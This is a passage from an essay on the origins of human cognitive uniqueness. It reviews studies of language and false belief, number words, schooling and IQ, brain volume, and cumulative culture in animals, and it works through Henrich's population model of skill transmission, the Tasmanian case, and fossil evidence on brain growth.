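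Two years later, some of the older signers had learned more signs for mental states, and their false-belief scores had improved too. They were already adults, so brain maturation alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. *Visible Social Interactions* adds that homesigners don't come to understand false beliefs just by watching people interact. People seem to need language, or at least the conversations it makes possible, to do well on these tasks.

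The studies involved few people, and someone who chooses the wrong picture in a false-belief task may still understand a good deal about other people in daily life. But the results complicate comparisons with apes. If an adult human can fail the task for lack of language, an ape's failure doesn't show that its brain is incapable of understanding beliefs.

### Exact numbers

Homesigners also have trouble with exact numbers. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied Nicaraguan homesigners who had jobs and used money. The homesigners held up fingers to show how many objects they had seen. Their answers were reliable up to about three but often only close for larger sets. They made the same kind of mistake when they had to match a set with an equal number of objects, which didn't require them to communicate a number. Nicaraguans who could hear but had never been to school could do these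 tasks, presumably because they knew the number words and how to count. So living among people who use numbers doesn't seem to be enough to learn exact numbers.

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have a full language but no words for exact numbers. In 2004, Peter Gordon reported that they had words for "one", "two" and "many", and made more errors matching sets of objects as the sets got larger. Michael Frank and colleagues concluded in 2008 that even the words for "one" and "two" were inexact. When the researchers started with ten objects and took them away one at a time, some speakers used the supposed word for "one" when as many as six were left.

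Frank's team also found that the Pirahã could match a row of objects one by one as long as they could see the row, but made mistakes when the researchers hid it or dropped the objects into a can. This suggests that the Pirahã understand what it means for two sets to be equal but have no good way of remembering an exact quantity. In a later experiment, English speakers made similar mistakes on some of the tasks while repeating speech, which kept them from counting in their heads.

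A number word lets a person remember one item, "seven", instead of seven separate objects. Cantlon and Piantadosi make the same point about the word "aunt", so these results are compatible with their view that capacity matters. The results also show that culture can increase what a person can do with a given capacity. Apes gain less from similar tools. The chimpanzee Ai learned to label small sets with numerals, but she needed a lot of training for each new one. Children also learn the first few number words slowly, but then they grasp how counting works and can apply it to the rest.

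### A year of school, a century of rising scores

People who stay at school longer have higher IQs, but this could be because clever children choose to stay rather than because schooling raises IQ. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob tried to separate the two explanations in a 2018 meta-analysis of three kinds of study, with data on more than 600,000 people.

| Comparison | IQ points per extra year of education |
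|---|---|
| People with different amounts of education, adjusting for an earlier test score | 1.2 |
| People before and after a law that made children stay at school longer | 2.1 |
| Children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The laws and cut-off dates are especially useful because children don't choose when they were born. The cut-off studies may give the largest figure because they tested children soon after the extra year, before any of the benefit could fade. All three kinds of study suggest that school raises test scores. But they mostly compare people who all had several years of school, and the first years may not have the same effect as later ones, so we can't multiply 5 points by 12 years and conclude that school raises scores by 60 points.

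It is less clear which abilities education improves. In 2015, Ritchie and two colleagues found that education's effect on test scores was better explained by gains in particular skills than by a rise in the general ability common to all the tests.

Average IQ scores also rose by roughly three points per decade through much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Over 80 years the rise amounts to about 24 points, so an average person from the start of that period would score around 76 by the standards of the end. Genes can't have changed that fast, and it is implausible that half of our great-grandparents were close to intellectually disabled. Better food and health probably contributed, as did longer schooling and more practice with abstract problems.

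Scores have since fallen in some countries. In Norway, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found both the rise and the later fall when they compared brothers. A shift in which families had more children couldn't produce a difference between brothers, so something in their surroundings must have changed.

### Do tests of self-control measure schooling?

Psychologists use "executive function" for the abilities that let people control their attention and behaviour, such as holding information in mind, resisting a habit and switching to a new rule. They usually treat these abilities as universal. In *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) point out that nearly all the evidence comes from industrialized societies where everyone goes to school.

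Researchers gave standard tests to 283 children and teenagers in four groups. One group came from the United Kingdom. Two came from closely related peoples in Kunene, a region on the border of Namibia and Angola, and of these, one went to good schools and the other had no schooling. The fourth group were Tsimane children in Bolivia, whose schooling was limited because they often shared no language with their teachers.

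In one test, children sort cards by colour and then sort the same cards by shape. British children can usually switch rules by age five. The table shows how many children over ten kept using the first rule, and how many children of all ages could repeat more than four words from a list.

| Group | Over-tens who did not switch rules | Children who recalled more than four words |
|---|---|---|
| UK | None | 27 of 76 |
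| Kunene, schooled | 1 of 41 | 7 of 207 across these three groups |
| Tsimane, limited schooling | 6 of 31 | |
| Kunene, unschooled | 7 of 20 | |

The British children did best even though they were the youngest group on average. Most children with little or no schooling couldn't repeat even two words in reverse order, although the experimenters explained the task up to four times.

The comparison between the two Kunene groups is the most informative, because they shared much of their culture but differed in schooling. The schooled group switched rules far more often, but schooling alone made little difference to how many animals or foods children could name in two minutes. After adjusting for age and sex, schooled Kunene children named about 13 fewer than the British children, and unschooled ones about 15 fewer. On that test, growing up in an industrialized society seems to matter much more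 than going to school.

The unschooled children may really have had less self-control, perhaps because of poor nutrition or stress. Kroupin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because a ten-year-old in rural Kunene looks after livestock and younger siblings, which is much harder than anything we ask of a British five-year-old. They also cite a study in which mostly unschooled adults beat schooled Westerners at a less arbitrary test of flexible thinking. But parents who send their children to school may differ from those who don't, and Kroupin and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that schooling is the cause.

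Henrich, one of the researchers, believes that formal education produces much of what psychologists regard as normal mental development, according to Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function* (2025). Kroupin says that the tests measure some universal capacities and some specific to particular cultures.

Kroupin and colleagues suggest that people can hold about four items in mind and remember more only with tricks they may learn through schooling, such as silently repeating a word list. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, rules became worth learning once a learner's memory could hold more than four or five items. If some of our memory beyond four items comes from schooling, then comparing schooled adults with monkeys exaggerates how much of the difference is inherited. But remembering words and remembering the positions of symbols are different tasks, so we can't simply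 subtract the effect of school from the human scores.

### Cognitive gadgets

Reading is the clearest example of a way of thinking that people get from culture. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so our genes can't have evolved for it. Yet learning to read changes the brain. In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned adults in Brazil and Portugal, some of whom had never learned to read. Written words produced a stronger response in one part of the visual cortex in those who could read. People who had learned to read only as adults showed much the same change.

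Heyes uses reading as a model for the other abilities she credits to culture. Skilled reading is fast and automatic, and it relies on much the same part of the brain in different people. If we didn't know its history, we might easily mistake it for an inborn ability. Heyes argues that psychologists have made this mistake about what she calls cognitive gadgets, such as imitation, language and understanding other minds. On her account, social experience builds the gadgets from an inherited starter kit of better learning, self-control and interest in other people. Groups with better gadgets do better, and their ways of raising children spread.

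She thinks, for example, that babies learn to imitate by connecting what they see with what they do. When a baby smiles, an adult often smiles back, so the baby comes to link the sight of a smile with the movement that produces one. This explanation would be hard to defend if newborns could already copy facial expressions, as some famous experiments seemed to show. But in 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no good evidence of imitation. Supporters of the original experiments have disputed the 2016 study's methods.

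The Nicaraguan false-belief results are also consistent with Heyes's view, because people with limited language had trouble with an ability that many psychologists consider inborn. But an ability can need experience without being built by it. A kitten that can't use one eye during its first months may never see properly with that eye, yet sight isn't a product of culture. Likewise, our genes could prepare us for language even though it fails to develop without input.

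The new sign language is another difficulty for Heyes. Homesigners invent gestures with some structure without a language to copy, and in Managua a community of children produced a full language within a few decades. If children have only a general ability to learn, it is surprising that they create something so like other human languages. Heyes could answer that the need to communicate leads any group of clever learners to develop similar languages.

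Apes raised by people are a more basic problem for Heyes's account, because they get much of the experience that supposedly builds the gadgets but develop only some of them. Heyes can reply that they lack the starter kit. That is probably true, but it means that a large part of the difference between people and apes is inherited. The better general learning in that kit is also fairly close to what Cantlon and Piantadosi propose.

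### Brain volume and IQ

People also differ in the size of their brains. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. The share of variance that a correlation accounts for is its square:

0.24² = 0.058, or about 6%

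IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if its correlation with brain volume is 0.24, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average should score about 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points higher on average. Many people with small brains still score higher than people with large ones.

Earlier estimates were larger. The first study to use brain scans found a correlation of 0.51, which would account for about a quarter of the variance. Later studies mostly found weaker correlations, and Pietschnig and colleagues think that selective reporting still inflates the average somewhat. Other researchers have argued that the correlation is about 0.4 when intelligence is measured with the best tests. The two groups disagree partly about whether to correct for samples in which people vary less than in the general population. Pietschnig's team got estimates from 0.10 to 0.37 across all the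 analysis choices they tried, some more reasonable than others.

Even a reliable correlation might not mean that larger brains make people more intelligent. Richer families, for instance, may give their children both better food and better schools. Comparing siblings removes many such differences between families. Early sibling studies found no link, but they had fewer than 100 participants. In 2019, James Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 within families among 1,022 people, after correcting for measurement error. They got a similar result from head circumference in a larger sample. So the sibling with the larger brain tends to score slightly higher, which makes it more likely that brain size itself has some effect on intelligence.

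Upbringing can affect brain size too. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (Mackes, Golm and colleagues, 2020) reports brain scans of 67 young adults who had spent the first weeks or years of their lives in terrible Romanian orphanages before British families adopted them. The Romanian adoptees' brains were 8.6% smaller on average than those of 21 adoptees from within the UK, and their IQs were about 11 points lower. Their brains were a further 3 cubic centimetres smaller, on average, for each extra month they had spent in an orphanage. Differences in birth weight, or in genes known to be linked to brain size, didn't explain the smaller brains.

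In a statistical model, brain volume accounted for about half of the 11 points. But the researchers measured volume and IQ at around the same age, so the model can't prove that smaller brains caused the lower scores. The children also weren't randomly assigned, and nobody had recorded exactly what they ate. If deprivation does shrink the brain, though, then some of the correlation between brain volume and IQ comes from upbringing.

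The comparison between men and women doesn't fit easily with a simple link between neurons and intelligence. Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?* gives averages of 23 billion neurons in the neocortex for men and 19 billion for women, a difference of about 21%, with no difference in average IQ. Test designers have often balanced or removed questions that favour one sex, so the equal averages are partly a result of test design. Still, a fifth more neurons clearly doesn't bring nearly a fifth more ability. Men's larger bodies may explain some of the extra neurons, or women's brains may differ in other ways that compensate.

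### Height, nutrition and the difference between species

Height shows why none of these results can explain what makes people different from apes. In rich countries, genes account for around 80% of the variation in height. But South Korean women born in the 1990s are about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier, mainly because of better food and health. Food accounts for little of the variation within a well-fed generation because nearly everybody has enough.

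We could make the opposite mistake in a country where some children starve and others eat well. Food might account for most of the variation in height there, but no diet would make a person as tall as a giraffe.

For the same reason, the brain-volume studies can't show what language contributes, and the Bucharest trial can't show what a human brain contributes.

An American adoption study from the 1940s shows that correlations alone can mislead. Marie Skodak and Harold Skeels followed 100 adopted children, whose average IQ at 13 was about 108. The biological mothers who took a test averaged only 86, which suggests that the adoptive homes raised the children's scores a great deal. Yet the children's scores correlated with those of their biological parents (0.31) and hardly at all with those of their adoptive parents, as if the adoptive homes had no effect. Kendler and colleagues explain that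 the two results are compatible, because a correlation ignores any gain that all the children share. The true gain was smaller than the 22-point gap between the averages, since about a third of that gap reflects the Flynn effect and the study probably underestimated the mothers' ability.

The 6% for brain volume has the same limitation, as we can see by using it to predict a chimpanzee's IQ. An average man's brain weighs about 1,325 grams and a chimpanzee's about 449. If the standard deviation among men is around 120 grams, the chimpanzee is 7.3 standard deviations below the average. At 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation, it should score 26 points below average, or 74, which is about the average for the Bucharest teenagers in foster care. People with that score can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee has ever done. Either brain size has a much larger effect between species than among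 people, or something other than size accounts for most of the difference.

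## How skills build up or are lost in groups

Number words, schools and sign languages all help people think, but someone had to invent them and others had to keep them in use. Studies of individuals can't show how a group comes to know so much. If other animals also build on what they learn from one another, cumulative culture can't fully explain what sets humans apart. If human groups with the same kind of brain have very different skills, the brain can't explain that difference.

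### Do other animals build on each other's discoveries?

Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) note in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* that whether an animal's culture counts as cumulative depends on the definition. Steady improvement is enough under a looser definition, but a stricter one also requires a result beyond what one individual could invent.

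A Japanese macaque called Imo began washing sand off sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports that within a decade macaques were dipping the potatoes in seawater between bites, possibly for the taste, and that some later dug their own pools away from thieves. The habit may have improved, but a clever macaque might have dug a pool without any of the earlier steps.

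Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, gave the same puzzle box to three species. Sliding a door released carrot. Pressing a button let the door slide further to release apple, and turning a dial let it slide further still to release a grape. Children aged three and four got stickers instead, which became larger and more attractive at each stage. The last row of the table comes from a later experiment by Reindl and colleagues with the same box.

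| Participants | Time with the box | Number who reached the third stage |
|---|---|---|
| 33 chimpanzees, in groups | 30 hours per group | 1 |
| About 20 capuchin monkeys, in one group | 53 hours | 0 |
| 35 children, in groups | 2.5 hours per group | 15 |
| 35 children, each alone | Up to 20 minutes each | 9 |

Another four chimpanzees and two capuchins reached the second stage. The researchers trained one female in each of four other chimpanzee groups to solve the whole box, but her example didn't help the others much.

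The children worked on the box together. They told each other what to do 23 times, for example to push a particular button, and gave away 215 stickers. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away any food, and chimpanzee mothers took food from their young more often than their young took it from them. Every child who reached the third stage had copied others or received instruction or a sticker. Dean and colleagues also looked for signs that theft, bullying by dominant animals or contentment with the first reward was holding the other species back, and found none. They concluded that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity.

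Reindl and colleagues then showed that children didn't need any of these to solve the box, since nine of the 35 who worked alone reached the third stage. Groups mainly seemed to help children get started: 27 of the 35 in groups solved at least the first stage, against 16 of those working alone. More children reached the third stage in groups than alone, 15 against nine, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps having other children around made the box more inviting.

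If a child can solve the box alone in 20 minutes and chimpanzees rarely solve it in 30 hours, a lack of teaching can't be the only reason the chimpanzees did worse. The children may have been better at solving such problems, or more used to toys with buttons and dials. The comparison of generosity isn't quite fair either. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the chimpanzee researcher Victoria Horner asked whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for sweets.

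### Learning what nobody in the group had invented

Some researchers think apes never copy a technique from each other. On this view, an ape that sees others cracking nuts learns that nuts are worth attention and then works out the method for itself. Ape traditions would therefore include only techniques that a single ape could invent.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer close. The researchers left a box and about 75 balls in each enclosure for three months. The chimpanzees tried hard, and each group once broke off the lid, but none of them worked the drawer successfully.

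The researchers then trained one female from each group for eight days while the others watched. Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned the skill. Those who had seen more successes tended to learn sooner, but Maggie saw 289 and never learned the skill, while Rachel succeeded after seeing nine.

These results make it hard to claim that chimpanzees can learn only what they could invent. But they don't show whether the chimpanzees who watched copied the sequence of actions or only noticed that the ball and the drawer mattered. The researchers had also moved the box to the fence and begun handing out the peanuts themselves, so the demonstrator wasn't the only change.

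Bumblebees, too, can learn from others a skill they didn't discover on their own. Bridges and colleagues built a small box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside and then push a red tab to reach sugar water. Bees in three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, and none opened one. Even the trained demonstrators wouldn't push the blue tab until the researchers temporarily put sugar under it. Yet five of 15 untrained bees learned both steps by foraging with a demonstrator for at most about 13 hours, without getting a reward for the first step.

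All five bees that learned the task had followed demonstrators that squeezed past the two tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned it. A bee that closely follows a squeezing demonstrator makes nearly the same movement and then finds sugar, so it may not need to imitate or understand anything. Bridges and colleagues also accept that one bee in a million might solve the box alone.

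In both experiments, people invented the technique and trained the first animals to use it. The animals passed on what they hadn't managed to invent themselves, but none of them had to improve it, which cumulative culture also requires. Chimpanzees seem reluctant to improve their techniques. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, they learned a laborious way to open a box and then saw a better one. Only a small minority switched while the old method still worked, but most did when the researchers made it much slower. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) found that most of the three- to five-year-olds they tested switched to a better method they had seen, although the children often tried the old one again.

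Wild chimpanzees may nevertheless have improved some techniques over many generations. The primatologist Christophe Boesch has argued that different communities added their own refinements to shared ways of cracking nuts and collecting honey and termites. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that he inferred this history from present differences between communities, because nobody observed the changes.

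Researchers have directly recorded changes in humpback whale song. The males in a population sing much the same song, which changes gradually as they learn from each other. In 2011, Ellen Garland and colleagues described songs spreading east across the South Pacific, from Australia to French Polynesia, over about a decade. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) says that humpback songs also become more complex. But when Jenny Allen and colleagues studied 13 years of songs from eastern Australia, they found that complexity built up only until a new song replaced the old one, and the new song was usually simpler. It isn't clear that a complex song works better than a simple one. The songs are good evidence that whales have culture, whatever their neuron counts turn out to be, but weaker evidence that the songs improve over time.

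### Open-ended culture

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that some animal cultures accumulate changes. They compare these cultures with two other ways animals pass on changes without altering their genes: epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit chemical marks that affect how genes work, and the effects of a parent's condition on its young. Crowded locusts, for instance, have offspring better suited to swarming, and the change builds up over several generations. In all these cases the accumulation eventually stops, but human culture, Morgan told SciTechDaily, can accumulate without ever having to stop.

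Homing pigeons' routes can improve only so far, since no route can be shorter than a straight line. Human inventions, by contrast, often make other inventions possible. *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* (Sterelny, 2023) gives the example of string. People who can make it for snares can also use it for nets, bows, bags, fitted clothes and bindings for stone tools, and each of these can lead to further inventions.

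Open-endedness seems to describe the difference between human and animal culture better than the claim that only people have cumulative culture. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already suggested this view. But it doesn't explain why only human culture is open-ended, and nobody can observe that a process will never stop. Morgan suggests that other animals may have trouble imagining long sequences of actions with smaller goals inside larger ones. If so, open-ended culture depends on an ability that individuals have. Cantlon and Piantadosi would say that this ability needs enough memory to hold the sequence.

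### The collective brain

Henrich puts more weight on the group. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023), he describes how Isaac Strain, an American naval officer, led 27 men into the forests of Panama in 1854 to look for a canal route. They ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. When their fish hook broke, they couldn't make a working replacement or the spears, traps and canoes that the Cuna used. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and six died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

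Strain's men had human brains, language and good reasons to cooperate, and monkeys were living well in the same forest. The Cuna had no better brains, but they had inherited centuries of local knowledge. A few weeks of hunger is a harsh test of what clever people could eventually work out, but a group that starts without such knowledge may not have much longer.

Part of the problem is how much there is to know. Sterelny notes that an observant person could discover almost any single fact about a useful plant, but foragers may recognise hundreds or even thousands of plants. Some knowledge is hard to discover because nobody can see why it matters. Cooks in parts of the Americas added wood ash to maize, which releases the vitamin niacin and prevents the disease pellagra. When researchers asked why, the cooks said it was just their custom.

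Henrich describes connected people as a collective brain. Having more people creates more chances for a lucky mistake or a good idea, and connections let others learn of it. So a larger, better-connected population should develop complex skills faster and lose fewer of them, even if its members are no cleverer.

### Henrich's model of skill and population

Henrich modeled part of this idea mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Suppose everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one, whose skill is z. Copying is imperfect, so the most common result is a skill of z − α, where α is the loss in copying. Learners also guess differently about how the expert does it, and β measures how widely their results spread. Most do worse than the expert, but a few do better by luck or insight.

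Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner has a skill of:

z − α + 0.577β

The next generation will copy the best of the N learners, so we need to know how good the best one is. Write m for the peak, z − α. The chance that one learner's skill is below some level x is:

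exp(−e^(−(x − m)/β))

The best learner is below x only if all N learners are, so we raise this chance to the power of N:

exp(−N × e^(−(x − m)/β)) = exp(−e^(−(x − m − β ln N)/β))

This is the same curve as before, moved up by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best learner's expected skill is therefore z − α + β(0.577 + ln N). The next generation copies that person with the same loss and the same spread, so average skill changes in each generation by:

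−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Copying errors lower skill by α, and the chance that someone does unusually well raises it by an amount that grows with the number of learners, N. Skill stays level when these effects are equal, at ln N = α/β − 0.577. This threshold is about 1,670 learners if α/β is 8, and about 4,550 if α/β is 9, as it might be for a skill that is harder to copy. The table shows the change in skill per generation in units of β.

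| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 8) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.21 | −2.21 |
| 1,000 | −0.52 | −1.52 |
| 4,000 | +0.87 | −0.13 |
| 10,000 | +1.79 | +0.79 |

A population of 4,000 would keep getting better at the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one. A skill can improve even though hardly any learners outdo the expert, only about one in 3,000 when α/β is 8.

Taken literally, the formula makes each skill improve or decline forever. A more realistic assumption is that a skill gets harder to copy as it becomes more complex, so α rises until improvement stops. Larger populations then settle at higher levels of skill. But the gain from each additional person shrinks quickly, because each tenfold increase in population adds the same 2.3β.

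The thresholds are only illustrations, because Henrich chose the values of α and β rather than measuring them. An error that adds 1 to α/β multiplies the threshold by 2.7, so almost any population could be above or below it. This makes the model hard to refute with a single case.

### Tasmania

Henrich's main case was Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, a few thousand Tasmanians were using about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than mainlanders used. They didn't make bone tools or eat scaled fish. Their ancestors had done both, but bone tools and fish remains become rare and then disappear from Tasmanian archaeological sites between roughly 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. Henrich argued that isolation left too few learners to maintain the more difficult skills.

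The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that Tasmanians may have had the tools they needed. He argued that among foragers worldwide, the number and complexity of tools depend on the environment and on how often people move camp, not on population size. People with another reliable source of food might sensibly stop fishing, and people who move often may not want to carry much. Read also questioned whether learners aim to copy the single most skilled person. Henrich replied that Read had misunderstood the model.

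Archaeologists can't easily tell whether Tasmanians forgot how to make a tool or stopped wanting it, because it disappears from the record either way. Some tools that Tasmanians lacked may also have appeared on the mainland only after the sea cut Tasmania off, in which case Tasmanians never lost them. The loss of bone tools is the best evidence for Henrich's view, because the tools would presumably still have been useful for making warm clothes in a cold climate.

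The Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer case of loss. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older people, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or pronged fishing spears. They went without these for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island taught them the skills again. They quickly took up the old tools, so they can't have stopped wanting them. This shows that a small group can lose valuable skills when a few experts die, although it doesn't test whether steady copying errors have the same effect.

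### Fishing tools on Pacific islands

One island can't show a general pattern, so Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies in 2010. They counted the kinds of fishing and shellfishing tools each had around the time of early European contact. All ten got food from the sea, which reduces the differences in what people needed.

Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Across all the islands, the correlation between the number of kinds of tool and the logarithm of population is 0.86. The relationship is weaker among islands with populations between these two. Yap had 43 kinds of tool for about 4,800 people, while the Trobriand Islands had only 19 for 8,000. Without Hawaii, the correlation falls to 0.68, though this estimate is imprecise because so few islands remain.

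Read disputed this result too, arguing that large islands may have more kinds of coast to fish, or enough people for some to specialise in fishing. Population could then be correlated with tools without affecting how well people copy. Kline and Boyd suggested that studies of foragers on continents found no effect of population because such groups can learn from their neighbours. The studies had no figures for this contact. A band of 300 people that regularly meets other bands may belong to a collective brain of many thousands.

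Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues published the most thorough criticism in 2016, *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't show the predicted relationship, and that the models depend on unrealistic assumptions about learning. For example, foragers often learn from their parents rather than searching the whole population for the best teacher.

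The effect of population size depends on that assumption. If each child copied only its own parent and everyone had the same number of children, average skill would change by −α + 0.577β in every generation, regardless of population size. Real learning seems to lie between the two extremes. Children may learn the basics at home and later improve by watching someone more skilled, in which case population size would still matter, but less.

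Henrich, Boyd, Kline and others replied that Vaesen's team had misunderstood the models, in which the relevant population is everyone who shares information, not just the members of one named group. The point is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Archaeologists can seldom measure how many people were learning from each other, and a researcher could always explain an awkward result by supposing that groups had more or less contact than it seemed.

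### Groups of different sizes in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can choose group sizes and assign people to groups at random. Any consistent difference in results between groups of different sizes then can't come from differences in their members' brains.

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had students play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. Everyone first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more if made properly. Players then made a series of attempts and could look at what others in their group had made. Larger groups improved the tools more often and were more likely to keep both, while small groups often lost the ability to make the net.

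In a different test, published in 2014, Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues had people recreate an image with unfamiliar editing software and then leave advice for the next participants. There were ten "generations" of five people. In one version, each person could learn from one member of the previous generation, and in the other, from all five. Skill rose much more when people could learn from all five, and by the end the weakest participant in that version did better than the strongest in the other. In a second experiment, an expert taught the first generation to tie a system of climbing knots. Later generations did worse, but those who could learn from five people lost less of the skill.

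Both versions had the same number of people, so this experiment tested the effect of connections more than population size. Having more teachers doesn't always help. Nicolas Fay and colleagues reported in 2019 that paper planes flew further over successive generations when each participant could learn from one or two earlier participants, but not when they could learn from four. The extra information may have been too much to remember. If so, what people gain from a larger group depends partly on their memory.

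The experiments show that a group's size and the connections between its members can affect skill when brains are the same. They can't show how much of the difference between Tasmania and the mainland came from these factors. Sixteen students playing a game for an afternoon are very different from thousands of people living over centuries, and the students could also draw on everything they had learned before they arrived.

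In the two-by-two table of brain and upbringing, then, how rich an upbringing can be depends on the group. A child in a small, isolated group may have devoted parents and still have less to learn from them than a child in a large group.

### Inventing as well as copying

*Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers have concentrated too much on how skills spread. A group also needs members who can produce new ideas and are willing to abandon old ones. Its members' memory, persistence, planning and other abilities could therefore limit its culture. For example, apprentice adze-makers in one New Guinean village start at 12 or 13 and may take ten years or more to reach the highest level. Someone who couldn't imagine the benefit would have little reason to do this.

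Bumblebees show the difference between spreading a skill and inventing one. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* reports that none of 291 untrained bees pulled a string to get an artificial flower out from under a clear table on their first five-minute attempt. Yet after one bee had learned the technique, it could spread to most of a colony's foragers. Singh and colleagues add that bees learn from each other by the same kind of association they use for everything else, in this case between other bees and food. In the mammals and flies that researchers have studied, much the same parts of the nervous system handle learning from others and learning alone. This supports the view that good social learning partly results from good learning in general.

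Even copying takes individual ability. A stone breaks differently each time, so nobody can make a handaxe by repeating someone else's exact movements. Sterelny says a skilled tracker can read combinations of footprints she has never seen before. Learning such a skill takes years of practice. Older people help a great deal by supplying tools, advice and a fairly safe place to make mistakes, but learners still have to work out much of the skill for themselves.

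In *Escaping optimization traps*, Winters (2019) used a computer model and found that individual innovation starts cumulative culture and that social transmission then helps sustain it. Henrich would answer that innovation depends on culture too. People often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, as with calculus and the telephone, because the necessary ideas are already in circulation. People also learned about thermodynamics from early steam engines before they used that knowledge to build better ones.

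Henrich's formula is compatible with both sides, because individual ability can affect α and β. People who remember a demonstration better lose less when copying it, and people who experiment more may produce a wider spread of results, though some of that spread is luck. If α/β fell from 8 to 4, the threshold would drop from 1,670 learners to about 31. If α/β rose to 16 because learners lost twice as much in copying, the threshold would be about five million. Chimpanzee communities seldom exceed 200, so if their α/β is close to 16, no realistic increase in numbers would let them build up difficult skills.

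## Fossil skulls, stone tools and models of brain growth

Our ancestors presumably once had traditions like those of chimpanzees, which never built up into difficult skills. The skulls and stone tools they left give a rough record of how that changed. Brains growing long before tools improved would suggest that brain capacity started the change, while the reverse order would suggest that culture did.

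In primates, the volume of the braincase in millilitres nearly equals the brain's mass in grams, so we can compare fossil skulls directly with living brains. The volumes below are approximate, and some come from only a few skulls. *Australopithecus* was an upright-walking African ape, and *Homo erectus* was an early human species that spread from Africa into Asia.

| Years ago | Brain volume (ml) | Tools and food |
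|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | *Australopithecus*, about 450 | Oldest claimed stone tools |
| 1.8–1.5 million | Early *Homo erectus*, 550–900 | First handaxes |
| 1 million | Later *Homo erectus*, about 1,000 | Early traces of fire in caves |
| 600,000–400,000 | *Homo heidelbergensis*, about 1,200 | Longer toolmaking sequences, then regular fires |
| 300,000 | Early *Homo sapiens*, 1,300–1,450 | Stone points fixed to shafts |
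| 100,000–40,000 | Neanderthals, about 1,450 | Glue made from birch bark |
| 11,000 | *Homo sapiens*, about 1,400 | Farming |

Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, reproduce a trend line from 233 fossil specimens that Philip Gingerich compiled:

ln V = 7.248 − 0.415t

A curve fitted to the fossil skulls, assuming a constant growth rate, gives a brain volume of 613 ml two million years ago, 1,095 ml 600,000 years ago and 1,405 ml today. At that rate, brain volume grew 1% every 24,000 years, or roughly a thousand generations. The real growth was less even. Gingerich found two periods of growth, each after a standstill, and the first began about two million years ago.

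Stone tools are much older than that. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates from the dates of known sites that human ancestors first flaked stone on purpose about 3.9 million years ago. Even without the oldest and most disputed site, the estimate is more than three million years. So toolmaking began at least a million years before brains began to grow. But these first tools were simple. Kanzi, the bonobo who learned lexigrams, also learned to knock sharp flakes off a stone, so an ape's brain is enough for the basic technique.

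It is hard to tell whether the first toolmakers learned from each other. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that knowledge of toolmaking ever died out. Toolmakers would have left such a record if they passed the technique down without interruption, but also if it was easy to reinvent.

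### When tools became too complex to invent alone

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for when toolmaking became too complex for one person to invent. They counted the steps in 62 ways of making stone tools, from 57 sites. To find out how many steps are possible without cumulative culture, they also counted the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, in stones flaked at random, and in the work of people with no toolmaking experience (ASU News, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). None of these took more than about six steps.

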